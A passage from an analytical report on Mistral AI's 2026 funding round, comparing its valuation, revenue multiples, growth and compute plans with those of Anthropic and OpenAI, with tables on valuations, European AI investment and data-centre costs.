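Anthropic's value also moves a great deal. It rose by almost $600 billion between its low in late November and the close on 30 November, from 54 times Mistral's to 79 times. Mistral's value may have changed that week too, but its valuation will stay at €21 billion until it next sells shares. Any ratio between the two companies' valuations after 19 November therefore compares a current price with an old one.

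### How the gap has changed

Bergqvist, Mistral's finance chief, told Reuters that the round made Mistral the second-highest-valued private technology group in Europe. The first is presumably Revolut, valued at $75 billion in November 2025, about three times as much as Mistral. In September 2026 Anthropic was worth about 13 times as much as Revolut, so the gap with the American AI companies is not unique to Mistral. The ranking excludes listed companies such as ASML and the German software maker SAP, which are much larger.

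A year earlier, Mistral's valuation was much closer to Anthropic's. ASML's investment in September 2025 valued Mistral at €11.7 billion, or $13.6 billion at the exchange rate used above. A funding round that month valued Anthropic at $183 billion, about 13 times as much, and youraireference.pages.dev (2026) gives the same figure for December. OpenAI was already far ahead. Its employees sold shares in October 2025 at a price that valued the company at $500 billion, 37 times as much as Mistral.

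| Date | Mistral | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic ÷ Mistral | OpenAI ÷ Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $13.6 billion | $183 billion | $500 billion | 13 | 37 |
| February 2026 | $13.6 billion | $380 billion | $500 billion | 28 | 37 |
| End of May 2026 | $13.6 billion | $965 billion | $852 billion | 71 | 63 |
| 8 September 2026 | $24.4 billion | $965 billion | $852 billion | 40 | 35 |
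| 19 November 2026 | $24.4 billion | about $1.75 trillion | $1.25 trillion | 72 | 51 |
| 4 December 2026 | $24.4 billion | about $2.2 trillion | $1.25 trillion | 89 | 51 |

The ratios change sharply because the three companies sold shares at different times. In May 2026 both American companies had new valuations while Mistral's was eight months old, which made the gap look unusually wide. Mistral's September round narrowed it by almost half.

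Comparing October 2025 with September 2026 is fairer, although OpenAI's latest valuation was more than five months old by then. Mistral's valuation rose by about 80% between those dates, roughly keeping pace with OpenAI's 70% rise, while Anthropic's more than quintupled. To be worth a thirteenth of Anthropic again, based on Anthropic's price on 4 December, Mistral would need a valuation of more than $160 billion, nearly seven times what its investors agreed to in September.

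## Why are OpenAI and Anthropic valued so much higher?

OpenAI and Anthropic are valued higher mainly because they have far more revenue. Investors paid about as much for each dollar of Mistral's yearly revenue as for each dollar of OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

A company's valuation is the product of two numbers:

valuation = yearly revenue × revenue multiple

One company can be worth forty times as much as another because it has forty times the revenue, because investors pay forty times as much for each dollar of revenue, or because of some mix of the two.

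Anthropic sold shares at a $965 billion valuation in May 2026, when its run-rate revenue had just passed $47 billion, so investors paid about 20.5 times revenue. Mistral's $24.4 billion valuation is 24.4 times the $1 billion of annual recurring revenue it hoped to reach by December. Anthropic's higher revenue therefore accounts for the fortyfold valuation gap in September, since it had 47 times the revenue Mistral was hoping for and a multiple 16% lower. At Anthropic's multiple, Mistral would have been worth about $20 billion.

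Mistral's valuation was also a higher multiple of revenue than Anthropic's in February. Anthropic's $380 billion valuation was 27 times its annualized revenue of $14 billion, while Mistral's valuation from the previous September was 34 times its annualized revenue of about $400 million.

### Mistral's revenue when it sold the shares

A fair comparison needs Mistral's actual ARR in September, not its target, but neither the company's announcement nor its finance chief gave that figure.

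The last actual figure is from February, when Mensch told the Financial Times that the run rate was "north of $400 million". PYMNTS's *Mistral Pushes EU AI Freedom as Revenues Top $400 Million* explains that this was the previous month's sales multiplied by 12, so Mistral sold about $33 million in January.

Mistral's revenue would have to grow 8.7% a month to go from $400 million at the end of January to $1 billion at the end of December. At that rate, it would have been about $730 million in early September. If it grew by the same dollar amount each month instead, it would have been about $795 million. Those estimates put Mistral's valuation at 31 to 33 times revenue. Anthropic's multiple in May was about two-thirds of that.

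This estimate assumes that Mistral will hit its target, and it combines a run rate with an ARR figure, which can include contracts that have not yet produced sales. Both may overstate Mistral's September revenue, so the true multiple could be above 33, which is already high.

### Run rates against booked revenue

Run rates are informal, and each company calculates them differently. OpenAI adds revenue from active subscriptions to a projection of a year's usage based on recent data, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI declined to explain its method.

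Resellers complicate the figures further. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's Claude models through their clouds. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 and the company keeps $20, Anthropic could count either $100 (gross) or $80 (net) as revenue. In June, Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) warned of a gap between Anthropic's run rate and the revenue in its audited accounts.

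Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was close to what its run rate implied. The run rate rose from about $30 billion in early April to $65 billion in July, so it averaged perhaps $45 billion over the quarter, which would produce about $11.3 billion of revenue. Anthropic booked $11.6 billion, according to the stock market filing figures in Sacra's *Anthropic*. That supports the run rate as a measure of Anthropic's sales, but OpenAI may still treat resold usage differently.

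Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17.0 billion, or $67.8 billion annualized. Sacra, which researches private companies, estimates that Anthropic's run rate had reached $80 billion by the end of October. OpenAI's accounts are private, but Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) says Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.7 times OpenAI's. That puts OpenAI's revenue at about $10 billion for the quarter, or $40 billion annualized. Its run rate at the end of September was higher, at about $50 billion, partly because its sales grew quickly during the quarter.

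| Company | Price used | Valuation | Yearly revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | September round | $24.4 billion | $1 billion (ARR target for December) | 24 |
| Mistral | September round | $24.4 billion | $730–795 million (estimated ARR in September) | 31–33 |
| Anthropic | May round | $965 billion | $47 billion (run rate) | 21 |
| Anthropic | Offer price, November | $1.5 trillion | $67.8 billion (third quarter × 4) | 22 |
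| Anthropic | Market price, 4 December | $2.2 trillion | $67.8 billion (third quarter × 4) | 32 |
| Anthropic | Market price, 4 December | $2.2 trillion | $80 billion (October run rate) | 27 |
| OpenAI | November round | $1.25 trillion | $50 billion (run rate) | 25 |
| OpenAI | November round | $1.25 trillion | $40 billion (third quarter × 4) | 31 |

These multiples all lie between 21 and 33, while the revenues differ by a factor of 40 or more. Revenue therefore accounts for nearly all of the gap under any reasonable choice of measure.

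Multiplying a recent quarter's revenue by four gives a fast-growing company a higher figure than its actual revenue over the past twelve months. Anthropic's revenue for the twelve months to September was about $35 billion, and its market value on 4 December was about 62 times that. Mistral has not published a comparable twelve-month figure.

### Growth

Investors normally pay a higher multiple of revenue for a company that is growing faster, because its revenue will soon be large enough to justify the price. On that basis, Anthropic should have had a much higher multiple than Mistral.

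Mistral grew fast in 2025. Sacra's *$400M/year Napoleon of sovereign AI* estimates that its ARR rose twentyfold in a year, from about $20 million to $400 million in January 2026. Figures from during that year are hard to reconcile. The Decoder's *Europe's Mistral AI likely surpasses $100 million in sales amid global growth* cites a Financial Times report, from before the September 2025 round, that put annual sales at probably more than $100 million. It adds that Mistral had recently signed contracts worth several hundred million dollars. The blog post *Mistral raises three billion and Anthropic raises 65* puts ARR at €300 million a year before the latest round. Both the sales and ARR figures could be right, since ARR is higher than annual sales when a company is growing fast.

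Mistral's target for 2026 implies much slower growth, about 2.5 times in eleven months. Bergqvist told Landauro and Howcroft that Mistral was the fastest-growing company in Europe, but Anthropic grew faster from a far larger base. Anthropic reported a run rate of about $9 billion at the end of 2025, and Sacra's October estimate is almost nine times that. Anthropic's run rate was 35 times Mistral's in February and at least 80 times Mistral's by the end of October, even if Mistral had already reached its December target.

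Anthropic's growth is slowing, but it is still faster than Mistral needs to meet its target. Anthropic's revenue rose 144% from the first quarter to the second and 47% from the second to the third. Growth of 47% every quarter would multiply revenue by 4.7 in a year. Mistral needs about 28% a quarter.

OpenAI's sales growth has been more erratic. Semafor's *OpenAI sales growth slows, unnerving investors ahead of planned IPO* (2026) reported in August that quarterly growth had slowed to 18%. Growth then jumped to about 50% in the third quarter, after OpenAI released GPT-6. Growth has since stopped. Forlini, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's own plan. Huxiu reports that OpenAI had expected to end the year at $70 billion or more. The Journal's sources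 blame the poor reception of GPT-6.2, but this can explain only part of the shortfall, because sales were already flat in October, before the model came out on 17 November.

If Mistral is on target, it has therefore been growing faster than OpenAI since September, at a similar multiple.

### Losses

Anthropic is close to breaking even on its operations. It lost $567 million in the third quarter, or 3% of revenue, after spending $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure. It blamed the fall in its margins mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing contracts. Price cuts also reduced its revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter.

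Anthropic's net loss for the quarter was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but $21.9 billion of that was an accounting charge, mostly on convertible notes. When Anthropic's shares rise in value, so do the shares it owes to the noteholders, and it records the increase as a loss although no cash leaves the company. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used.

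OpenAI loses much more. Landymore reports an operating loss of $13.5 billion last quarter, so it spent well over two dollars for each dollar of revenue. According to Huxiu, OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion of cash this year, 80% more than it forecast in January, and another $40 billion next year. It can afford this for a while. *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026) reports that OpenAI held more than $130 billion in cash at the end of September but had promised to buy about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade.

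Mistral's multiple is at least as high as Anthropic's was in May. Mistral gave no profit or loss figure with its round, so outsiders cannot tell whether its margins are better or worse than Anthropic's.

### Customers

If Mistral's roughly 125 large customers provided all of its $1 billion revenue target, they would pay an average of $8 million each. Their actual average is lower because Mistral also sells to developers and smaller firms.

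Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 in the twelve months to September. They spent $26.1 billion in total, an average of about $2.2 million. Mistral's big customers may spend as much on average, or more, but Anthropic has almost a hundred times as many. This comparison is rough because the two companies define a big customer differently.

Anthropic's five biggest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. They spent about $1.7 billion each on average, more than Mistral hopes to earn from all its customers in a year.

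Anthropic's revenue also grows because existing customers spend more. Those who were already paying a year earlier now spend about nine times as much as they did then. Usage fees make up 79% of revenue, so customers pay more as they hand over longer tasks. An AI agent that reads files, writes code and runs tests may call the model many times for one task. SiliconANGLE (2026) names the programming tool Claude Code as one of the main contributors to this growth.

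Usage fees can fall as quickly as they rise. At the end of September, Anthropic's customers were contractually committed to only $13.8 billion of future revenue, less than the company had booked in the previous three months. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) warns that a revolt against AI costs would hurt Anthropic more than its rivals because it depends on businesses. One commentator in the article argues that some open models are as good "without the price tag". Anthropic grew strongly for five months after that warning, so any revolt has been small so far.

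OpenAI depends more on consumers. More than 100 million people now pay for ChatGPT, according to Huxiu, and advertising brings in another $3 billion a year, about 6% of revenue. Mistral has no consumer business of comparable size.

### Europe's supply of capital

Revenue explains the gap in an accounting sense, but companies need money to build products before they can sell them. Mistral might have earned more if it could have spent more sooner.

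European AI companies raise much less than American ones, and the gap is growing. The figures below are PitchBook data from Rajan and Allaway.

| Year | AI venture investment in Europe | AI venture investment in the US | Europe as a share of the US figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | €15.2 billion | €63.8 billion | 24% |
| 2024 | €18.5 billion | €102.9 billion | 18% |
| 2025 | €24.8 billion | €180.5 billion | 14% |
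| 2026, to 20 March | €12.7 billion | €181.5 billion | 7% |

European investment grew in both 2024 and 2025, and in the first eleven weeks of 2026 it reached half of the 2025 total. Europe's share fell because American investment grew faster.

Two deals probably account for most of the American total, and so for most of Europe's shortfall in early 2026. Anthropic's February round was worth about €26 billion. The American total could hardly have reached €181.5 billion without OpenAI's round as well, although OpenAI did not announce its completion until 31 March. If the data include all €105 billion of that round, the rest of the American AI industry raised about €50 billion, and European companies raised a quarter as much.

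Europe's venture funds are too small for rounds like Mistral's. In the first quarter of 2026, 37 European funds raised a total of €3.5 billion, only slightly more than Mistral raised in September. The largest fund raised €387 million, which would cover 13% of Mistral's round, and venture funds normally spread their money across many companies.

Other kinds of investor fill the gap. Rajan and Allaway find that deals involving nontraditional investors, such as corporations, private equity firms and hedge funds, made up a record 82% of European venture investment by value that quarter. Deals involving corporations made up 59%. Mistral fits this pattern, as a chip-equipment maker led one of its rounds and a chipmaker led the next.

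Late-stage investors also need a way to sell their stakes, and a fund has less reason to invest a large sum without a good prospect of doing so. PitchBook counts only 72 European AI companies that are likely to go public, far fewer than in the US.

### The Scaleup Europe Fund

The European Commission set up the Scaleup Europe Fund to address this shortage. The fund has about €5 billion, nearly 13 times as much as the largest venture fund that closed in Europe in the first quarter. According to The Next Web, it is meant to keep Europe's largest technology companies from having to raise money abroad. In May 2026, EQT won the contract to manage the fund.

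Its first investment, dated 5 August, was in ICEYE, a Finnish company that operates radar satellites. *Mistral raises three billion and Anthropic raises 65* gives the amount as €1 billion but does not specify whether this was the fund's own money or the whole round. The whole round is more likely, because putting a fifth of the fund's capital into its first company would be unusually risky.

The fund has not disclosed how much it invested in Mistral. The amount was probably in the hundreds of millions of euros, since the fund presumably put in less than Samsung's reported €1 billion and shared the European half of the round with several banks, asset managers and public investors.

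A fund of this size can lead Europe's biggest funding rounds, but it cannot finance a European company on OpenAI's scale. Its entire €5 billion is less than 5% of what OpenAI raised in March and about 9% of what Anthropic raised in May. Even with the fund, Mistral still relied on foreign investors.

### Does Europe underfund good companies?

A shortage of capital could have lowered the price of Mistral's shares or limited what it could spend in earlier years.

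Mistral's multiple is no lower than those of its American rivals, which suggests that its shares are not underpriced. Its multiple should be lower if European investors were too few or too timid to pay what the company was worth. American investors could also have bid the price up. Mistral's existing American backers know the company well and could have offered it far more money than they did, so their restraint is better explained by their view of its prospects than by its being based in Europe.

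There is a stronger case that Mistral lacked money earlier. *Qu'est-il advenu de la startup française Mistral AI ?*, an article on the French developer site Developpez.com, argues that it lost ground to American and Chinese companies because it lacked computing power and funding. Sacra's *Mistral* adds that American competitors can pay researchers more.

Before 2026, Mistral had raised about €2.8 billion ($3.2 billion) in equity. Anthropic had raised about $30 billion, based on Sacra's total of $125 billion minus Anthropic's two big private rounds of 2026. Anthropic had therefore raised roughly nine times as much money as Mistral, but at the turn of the year it had about 22 times as much revenue, which is more than twice as much per dollar raised.

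Anthropic is two years older than Mistral, and returns may rise with scale if customers will pay far more for the best model than for one slightly behind it. Mistral's lack of capital could then explain more than the ninefold difference suggests. But Anthropic's funding was also partly a result of its success. Investors gave it $95 billion in early 2026 because its revenue was already growing quickly.

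Demand in Europe is also weak, and a bigger fund would not change that. About 13.5% of EU businesses use AI, according to Mealha in *Mistral AI raises record €3 billion in Samsung-led funding round*. The French state's contract with Mistral is worth €6 million over two years.

### Are the American companies priced as winners?

Investors may also be paying for future revenue because they expect a few companies to win most of a very large market. Anthropic internally projects revenue of roughly $200 billion in 2028, according to SentiSense's *Anthropic Reports $11.5B Revenue in Second Quarter*. It would have to triple its third-quarter revenue pace to reach that figure.

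At the price on 4 December, Anthropic was worth about 11 times that projected revenue. If it kept a quarter of that revenue as profit (an assumption, not a forecast), it would earn $50 billion, and its shares would cost 44 times those earnings. That is expensive for a mature company but not for one still growing fast. Mistral would be worth 11 times its 2028 revenue if that revenue reached $2.2 billion, slightly more than twice its target for this year, so its investors are betting on a much smaller business.

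Customers can switch providers easily, which is the weak point in this explanation. Sacra notes that companies often use both Anthropic and OpenAI and move work between them as new releases change which model is best for a task. GPT-6 helped OpenAI's revenue grow by half in a quarter, but two months later its growth had stopped. Investors could therefore be right that the market will be enormous but wrong about which companies will dominate it.

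### Are the American prices inflated?

Rolfes (2026), a PitchBook analyst, argued in June that either Anthropic or OpenAI was mispriced. PitchBook scores the quality of AI businesses out of ten and gave Anthropic 8.2 and OpenAI 4.8. At their valuations at the time, investors were paying $118 billion per point for Anthropic and $178 billion per point for OpenAI.

That difference has since almost disappeared. With the same scores, the latest prices come to about $265 billion per point for Anthropic and $260 billion for OpenAI. The gap closed because investors paid much more for Anthropic, not less for OpenAI. The method assumes, for no particular reason, that a company with twice the score should be worth twice as much, so the similar figures are little help in judging whether both prices are too high.

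OpenAI's latest round offers better evidence of strain. Dina (2026), citing the Financial Times in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*, reports that the company cut its target from about $30 billion to $20 billion after some investors reduced their commitments during a fall in AI shares. *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026) links the fall in shares to doubts about whether spending on data centres and chips will earn enough. Investors had agreed to a price almost 50% higher than in March before they learned that revenue had been flat in October and November, and they might well have offered less if they had known.

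Mistral's multiple is just as high, however, so inflated prices would not explain the gap. If investors valued AI companies at only ten times revenue, Anthropic, at $67.8 billion a year, would fall to $678 billion. Mistral would fall to $10 billion even if it met its revenue target, and Anthropic would still be worth 68 times as much. Rajan and Allaway warn that a change in investor sentiment about AI valuations could spread through the whole European venture market, where AI already receives more than 60% of the money.

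Inflated valuations could explain the gap only if investors had overpriced OpenAI and Anthropic but priced Mistral correctly. Even if Anthropic's valuation fell to ten times its revenue and Mistral's stayed the same, Anthropic would be worth 28 times as much as Mistral.

### Is Mistral in a different business?

Mistral now competes with OpenAI and Anthropic for only part of their market. Sacra dates the change to the winter of 2024–25, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released open models that were cheaper and more capable than Mistral's. Mistral then focused on private installations, tools and engineering support for banks, manufacturers and shipping companies, mostly outside the US. According to VentureBeat, Mensch told an audience that a company selling AI to businesses needs "to own the full stack", from the data centre to the finished product.

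The companies' sales methods explain the difference in revenue better than a shortage of capital does. Mistral wins customers one at a time and sends engineers to work with them, so its sales depend on how many engineers it can hire. Anthropic can sell more usage to 40 million small customers without meeting them. Mistral's approach may produce loyal customers, but it is unlikely to increase revenue ninefold in ten months.

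It also makes Mistral's multiple harder to justify. Investors usually pay less per dollar of revenue for engineering services and rented computers than for software, because each extra sale costs more to deliver. Yet they paid more per dollar of revenue for Mistral than they had for Anthropic in May.

Some of Mistral's investors wanted more than a financial return, so they could accept a high price. Samsung gets AI it can run inside its chip factories, and the European Commission gets a European supplier that might otherwise have sold itself abroad. But BlackRock, Advent and the American venture firms invested in the same round without such a motive. They may think that a company with $1 billion of revenue has more room to grow than one with $70 billion.

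## How much computing power can Mistral afford?

If Mistral spent the whole €3 billion on an AI data centre, it would get about 74 megawatts, less than a tenth of the capacity of the largest site now operating. It can get more capacity than that because banks, customers and landlords pay for part of it. Its target of 200 megawatts by the end of 2027 therefore looks affordable, but its target of a gigawatt by 2030 would cost almost twice what the company is worth.

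### Why a lab needs so many chips

The number of chips a lab has limits the models it can train. Suppose a model takes 4,000 chips 100 days to train. With 40,000 chips, the lab could train it in about ten days, or use the full 100 days to train a model that needs ten times as much calculation. Having the chips in one place helps because they constantly exchange results during training. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres, notes that larger single sites make it easier to train more capable models.

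Once a lab has finished a model, its supply of chips limits how much access it can sell. Every answer takes up chip time, and a provider with no spare chips has to make customers wait or turn them away. AI agents add to the demand for chips. At a conference in May, reported in VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Vibe, expands into industrial AI* (2026), Mistral's chief scientist, Guillaume Lample, called agents "extremely token-hungry" (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). Timothée Lacroix, the chief technology officer, said that compute was getting scarcer and that Mistral was building data centres partly to secure a supply for itself and its customers.

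### The sites

Mistral's main site is at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris, in a data centre that the French company Eclairion built. Laurent (2026), in *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU*, gives the site's planned capacity as 44 megawatts of IT power, which is the electricity for the computers, excluding cooling. Fluidstack was supposed to help assemble the system, but Laurent cites a Bloomberg report that Fluidstack now prefers to invest in the United States.

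According to Mistral's *The frontier AI cloud*, the company approved the idea for the project in April 2025, received its first Nvidia racks that July and took on its first outside customers in March 2026.

Mistral originally planned for 18,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell processors, according to The Decoder's *Mistral AI launches Mistral Compute to deliver private AI infrastructure*, and it has probably come close to that. It borrowed money in March 2026 for 13,800 of them, and it trained Large 4, the model it released in October, on 3,800. If these are separate batches, the total is 17,600, or 2.5 kilowatts of the site's power for each processor. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, described the Large 4 cluster as a 10-megawatt one, according to Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*. That is 2.6 kilowatts per processor, which is consistent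 with the figure for the whole site. These numbers suggest that Mistral trained its largest model on less than a quarter of its chips.

The second French site, at Les Ulis, is much smaller. Mistral announced it in May as a 10-megawatt inference centre due to open in the third quarter of 2026. In September, Mealha still counted only one running facility, outside Paris, and another under construction in Sweden.

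The Swedish site is in Borlänge. EcoDataCenter (2026), the local company that will design, build and operate it, expects it to open in 2027. It will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, the generation after Grace Blackwell. Mistral and EcoDataCenter described the project as a €1.2 billion investment. BeBeez's *French AI firm Mistral signs $1.2bn deal to build EcoDataCenter facility* (2026) reports that Mistral is leasing the space.

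AI Directory's *Mistral AI plans €1.2B Sweden AI data center* gives the Swedish site's capacity as 23 megawatts and its opening date as the second quarter of 2026. The capacity figure is doubtful because €1.2 billion would be a high price for 23 megawatts. The sum may include years of rent, or 23 megawatts may be only the first stage.

| Site | IT power | Opening | Who provides the building |
|---|---|---|---|
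| Bruyères-le-Châtel | 44 MW | Running since early 2026 | Eclairion |
| Les Ulis | 10 MW | Planned for the third quarter of 2026 | – |
| Borlänge, Sweden | about 23 MW | 2027 | EcoDataCenter |

These sites add up to 77 megawatts, though some press accounts make the total look larger. The Next Web's *Five of Europe’s biggest companies just bought compute Mistral has not built* lists both a 40-megawatt cluster at an Eclairion facility and the 44-megawatt site, but these are almost certainly the same place.

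According to RTÉ, the sites are part of a €4 billion investment strategy that should bring Mistral to 200 megawatts by the end of 2027 and 1 gigawatt by 2030. To reach the 2027 target, Mistral needs another 123 megawatts in about a year, and it has not named a site for them.

Mistral is also a partner in a far bigger project, a planned 1.4-gigawatt campus at Fouju, near Paris, with Nvidia, Bpifrance and MGX, an investment fund from the United Arab Emirates. The campus may or may not count towards the 2030 target. A deputy's written question in the Assemblée nationale gives the cost as €30–50 billion, most of it Emirati money, and the opening date as 2028. Mistral could use part of the campus without paying for most of it.

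### What €3 billion would buy

Mistral's €3 billion was worth about $3.49 billion at the exchange rate in September. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports an estimate by Foxconn, the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, of up to $47 billion for a gigawatt of Vera Rubin capacity. At that price:

$3.49 billion ÷ $47 billion per gigawatt = 0.074 gigawatts, or 74 megawatts

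Other estimates differ somewhat. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports estimates of $35 billion from the research firm Bernstein and $50–60 billion from Nvidia. Mensch has used a figure of about $50 billion.

| Estimate | Cost of a gigawatt | What €3 billion buys |
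|---|---|---|
| Bernstein | $35 billion | 100 MW |
| Epoch AI | $44 billion | 79 MW |
| Foxconn, for Vera Rubin | up to $47 billion | 74 MW |
| Mensch | about $50 billion | 70 MW |
| Nvidia | $50–60 billion | 58–70 MW |

Bernstein's figure is lower partly because it assumes an older generation of chips, at $5.9 million for each rack and the infrastructure around it. Foxconn puts a Vera Rubin rack alone at $9.1 million. Bernstein also suspects that Nvidia has future chips in mind. The cost of one real project falls within the range. Epoch AI expects a site under construction at Narvik in Norway, where Microsoft will probably be the user, to reach 92 megawatts for $3.5 billion, almost exactly the size of Mistral's round.

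Mistral would then have to pay for electricity. Foxconn puts this at about $1.3 billion a year per gigawatt, so 74 megawatts would cost almost $100 million a year.

Mistral could have a landlord pay for the building, as in Sweden, and buy only the racks. Foxconn's gigawatt needs about 3,557 racks, which cost $32 billion together, and the other $15 billion or so is for everything around them. At that price, €3 billion would buy enough racks for about 108 megawatts. The €4 billion programme would cover 143 megawatts on the same terms, or 99 if Mistral paid for the buildings too, so it would fall short of 200 megawatts either way.

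Loans could close that gap. Bruyères-le-Châtel and Les Ulis provide 54 megawatts, so Mistral needs 146 more to reach 200, and the racks would cost about $4.7 billion. Assuming banks lent 70% of that, Mistral would have to find $1.4 billion, or about 40% of its September round. A lack of money is therefore unlikely to stop Mistral. Finding sites, grid connections and chips within a year will be harder.

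A gigawatt would cost $47 billion, which is more than 13 times what Mistral raised in September and 1.9 times the $24.4 billion at which investors valued the company. It would also need more electricity than is currently allocated to all the data centres in France together, which The Next Web's *France thinks cheap power is its AI edge* reports is less than a gigawatt. Mistral plans to spread its own gigawatt across the EU, but it will compete for power with much richer companies. SoftBank alone plans a French site that would draw 3–5 gigawatts.

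Mealha quotes Mensch as predicting far slower growth, with the compute Mistral owns expected to "grow around 100% in the next five years". That would leave the company with less than 100 megawatts. Mensch probably meant that Mistral would come to own nearly 100% of the compute it uses, because he had just said that it planned to rely fully on capacity it built itself.

### Who else pays

Banks were the first outside source of money. In March 2026, seven of them lent Mistral $830 million (€722 million) for the 13,800 processors at Bruyères-le-Châtel, or about $60,000 per processor. The lenders were Bpifrance, BNP Paribas, Crédit Agricole, HSBC, La Banque Postale, Natixis and the Japanese bank MUFG.

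Linklaters, the law firm that advised the banks, calls the loan the first "limited recourse" financing of AI chips in Europe. In such a loan, the lenders rely mainly on the project they finance for repayment. If it fails, they can take the chips and the income from them but have only a limited claim on the rest of Mistral. This protects shareholders but exposes the banks if the chips don't earn enough. AI chips also lose value quickly as better ones come out, so a lender will want customers signed up for the length of the loan.

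Microsoft is by far the biggest such customer. On 21 July 2026, Microsoft and Mistral announced a "multibillion-dollar agreement" under which Mistral will add thousands of Vera Rubin processors and Microsoft will use part of the capacity (Microsoft, 2026). Dastin reports in *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal* that customers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, will be able to develop software in Mistral's French data centres. Microsoft gets more capacity in Europe without building it, and it took no new stake in Mistral.

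Mensch declined to give Dastin any details of the agreement. It is unknown how much Microsoft will pay, for how long and for what share of the chips, or whether it will pay anything before the chips are running. Even a promise to pay later would help Mistral borrow, since banks lend more readily against a long contract with a customer as safe as Microsoft. But Mistral can't train its own models on chips that Microsoft is using.

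In August Mistral offered other customers something similar. Mistral's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) introduces "European Compute Units", which give companies that make a multi-year commitment access to data centres that Mistral will build. The first five buyers were ASML, the travel-technology company Amadeus, the consultancy Capgemini, the shipping group CMA CGM and the French state financial institution Caisse des Dépôts. They can use their units for any of Mistral's computing products.

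The Next Web calls this a forward sale, in which customers commit money now for compute that arrives later. Lacroix has said that the commitments last around five years, with no early exit, so the buyers bear the risk that Mistral builds late. It is less clear whether they are paying in advance, because Mistral's announcement mentions commitments that "can support infrastructure" but no upfront payments. The units may work more like the Microsoft contract, as commitments that Mistral can show to a bank when it seeks a loan.

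Mistral has not published the volumes, prices or delivery dates, so the scheme could be worth anything from millions of euros to billions. The list of buyers is also weaker evidence of demand than it looks, because ASML is a large shareholder in Mistral and Caisse des Dépôts belongs to the French state, which wants a national AI champion.

### The distance to the American labs

In September 2026, the largest operating AI data centre was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with about 946 megawatts of IT power. By November, a site that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle had overtaken it, with about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Bruyères-le-Châtel has less than 5% of the power of either. The 74 megawatts that €3 billion would buy is about 8% of Colossus 2's power.

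Mistral's target for 2030, spread over several sites, is about the size of this one site that Anthropic already uses. The American sites will grow too. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

The gap in planned spending is wider still. Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in a securities filing on 2 November, Fortune reported. That is 257 times Mistral's September round and about 190 times its €4 billion programme, although Anthropic was worth only 40 times as much as Mistral in September. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic's commitments run over many years and much of the money will go on renting computers, at prices that include electricity and the provider's profit. But Anthropic actually spent $9.9 billion on computing and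 infrastructure in the third quarter alone, almost three times what Mistral raised in September.

Mistral's plans are modest by European standards too. Its whole programme costs half of what the Dutch cloud company Nebius is spending on a single site at Béthune, near Lille. Nebius is putting €8 billion into the site and plans to open it at the end of 2026, according to *Nebius lève encore 250 millions d’euros pour son data center* (Mestayer, 2026).

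### Does Mistral now have as much compute as the Chinese labs?

Mensch told the Financial Times that after the round Mistral would control compute "very comparable to what the Chinese labs have", according to The French Tech Journal. He argues that the Chinese labs have kept up with OpenAI and Anthropic at a fraction of the cost, so Mistral could do the same with similar resources.

The claim is hard to check directly because Chinese labs disclose little about their chips. The best public comparison is a data centre Huawei built at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) estimates that it has 170 megawatts of power, cost $6.4 billion and can do as much computing as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, an older model that Epoch uses as its unit. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026) puts this at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

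Colossus 2 therefore provides the equivalent of roughly 1,200 H100s per megawatt. If Mistral's processors match that, its 44 megawatts would equal about 54,000 H100s, or two-thirds of Horinger's capacity with a quarter of the power.

Mistral can also buy Nvidia's newest chips, while American export controls restrict sales to China and Horinger runs on Huawei's Ascend processors. Mistral can therefore get much more computing for its money. Horinger cost about $79,000 per H100 equivalent, while Epoch expects the Narvik site to provide 265,000 H100 equivalents for $3.5 billion, or about $13,000 each. This comparison overstates Mistral's advantage, since Narvik is unfinished and will have newer chips than Horinger. But if Mistral spent half of its round at Narvik's prices, it would add about 130,000 H100 equivalents. Its total would then be about 185,000, more than double Horinger's present capacity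 and above the 141,000 that Epoch projects for Horinger.

But Horinger is only one site, and it belongs to Huawei, a chip supplier rather than an AI lab. Huawei has another large site at Wuhu, and Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, runs one of the world's biggest cloud businesses. DeepSeek also has money to spend, having raised more than $7 billion in a single round, according to Electron Libre's *Mistral raises €3 billion and puts Europe back on the AI map*. Mensch's claim is plausible if he meant China's AI start-ups and Mistral builds the capacity before they add much more, but it is very unlikely to be true of Alibaba.

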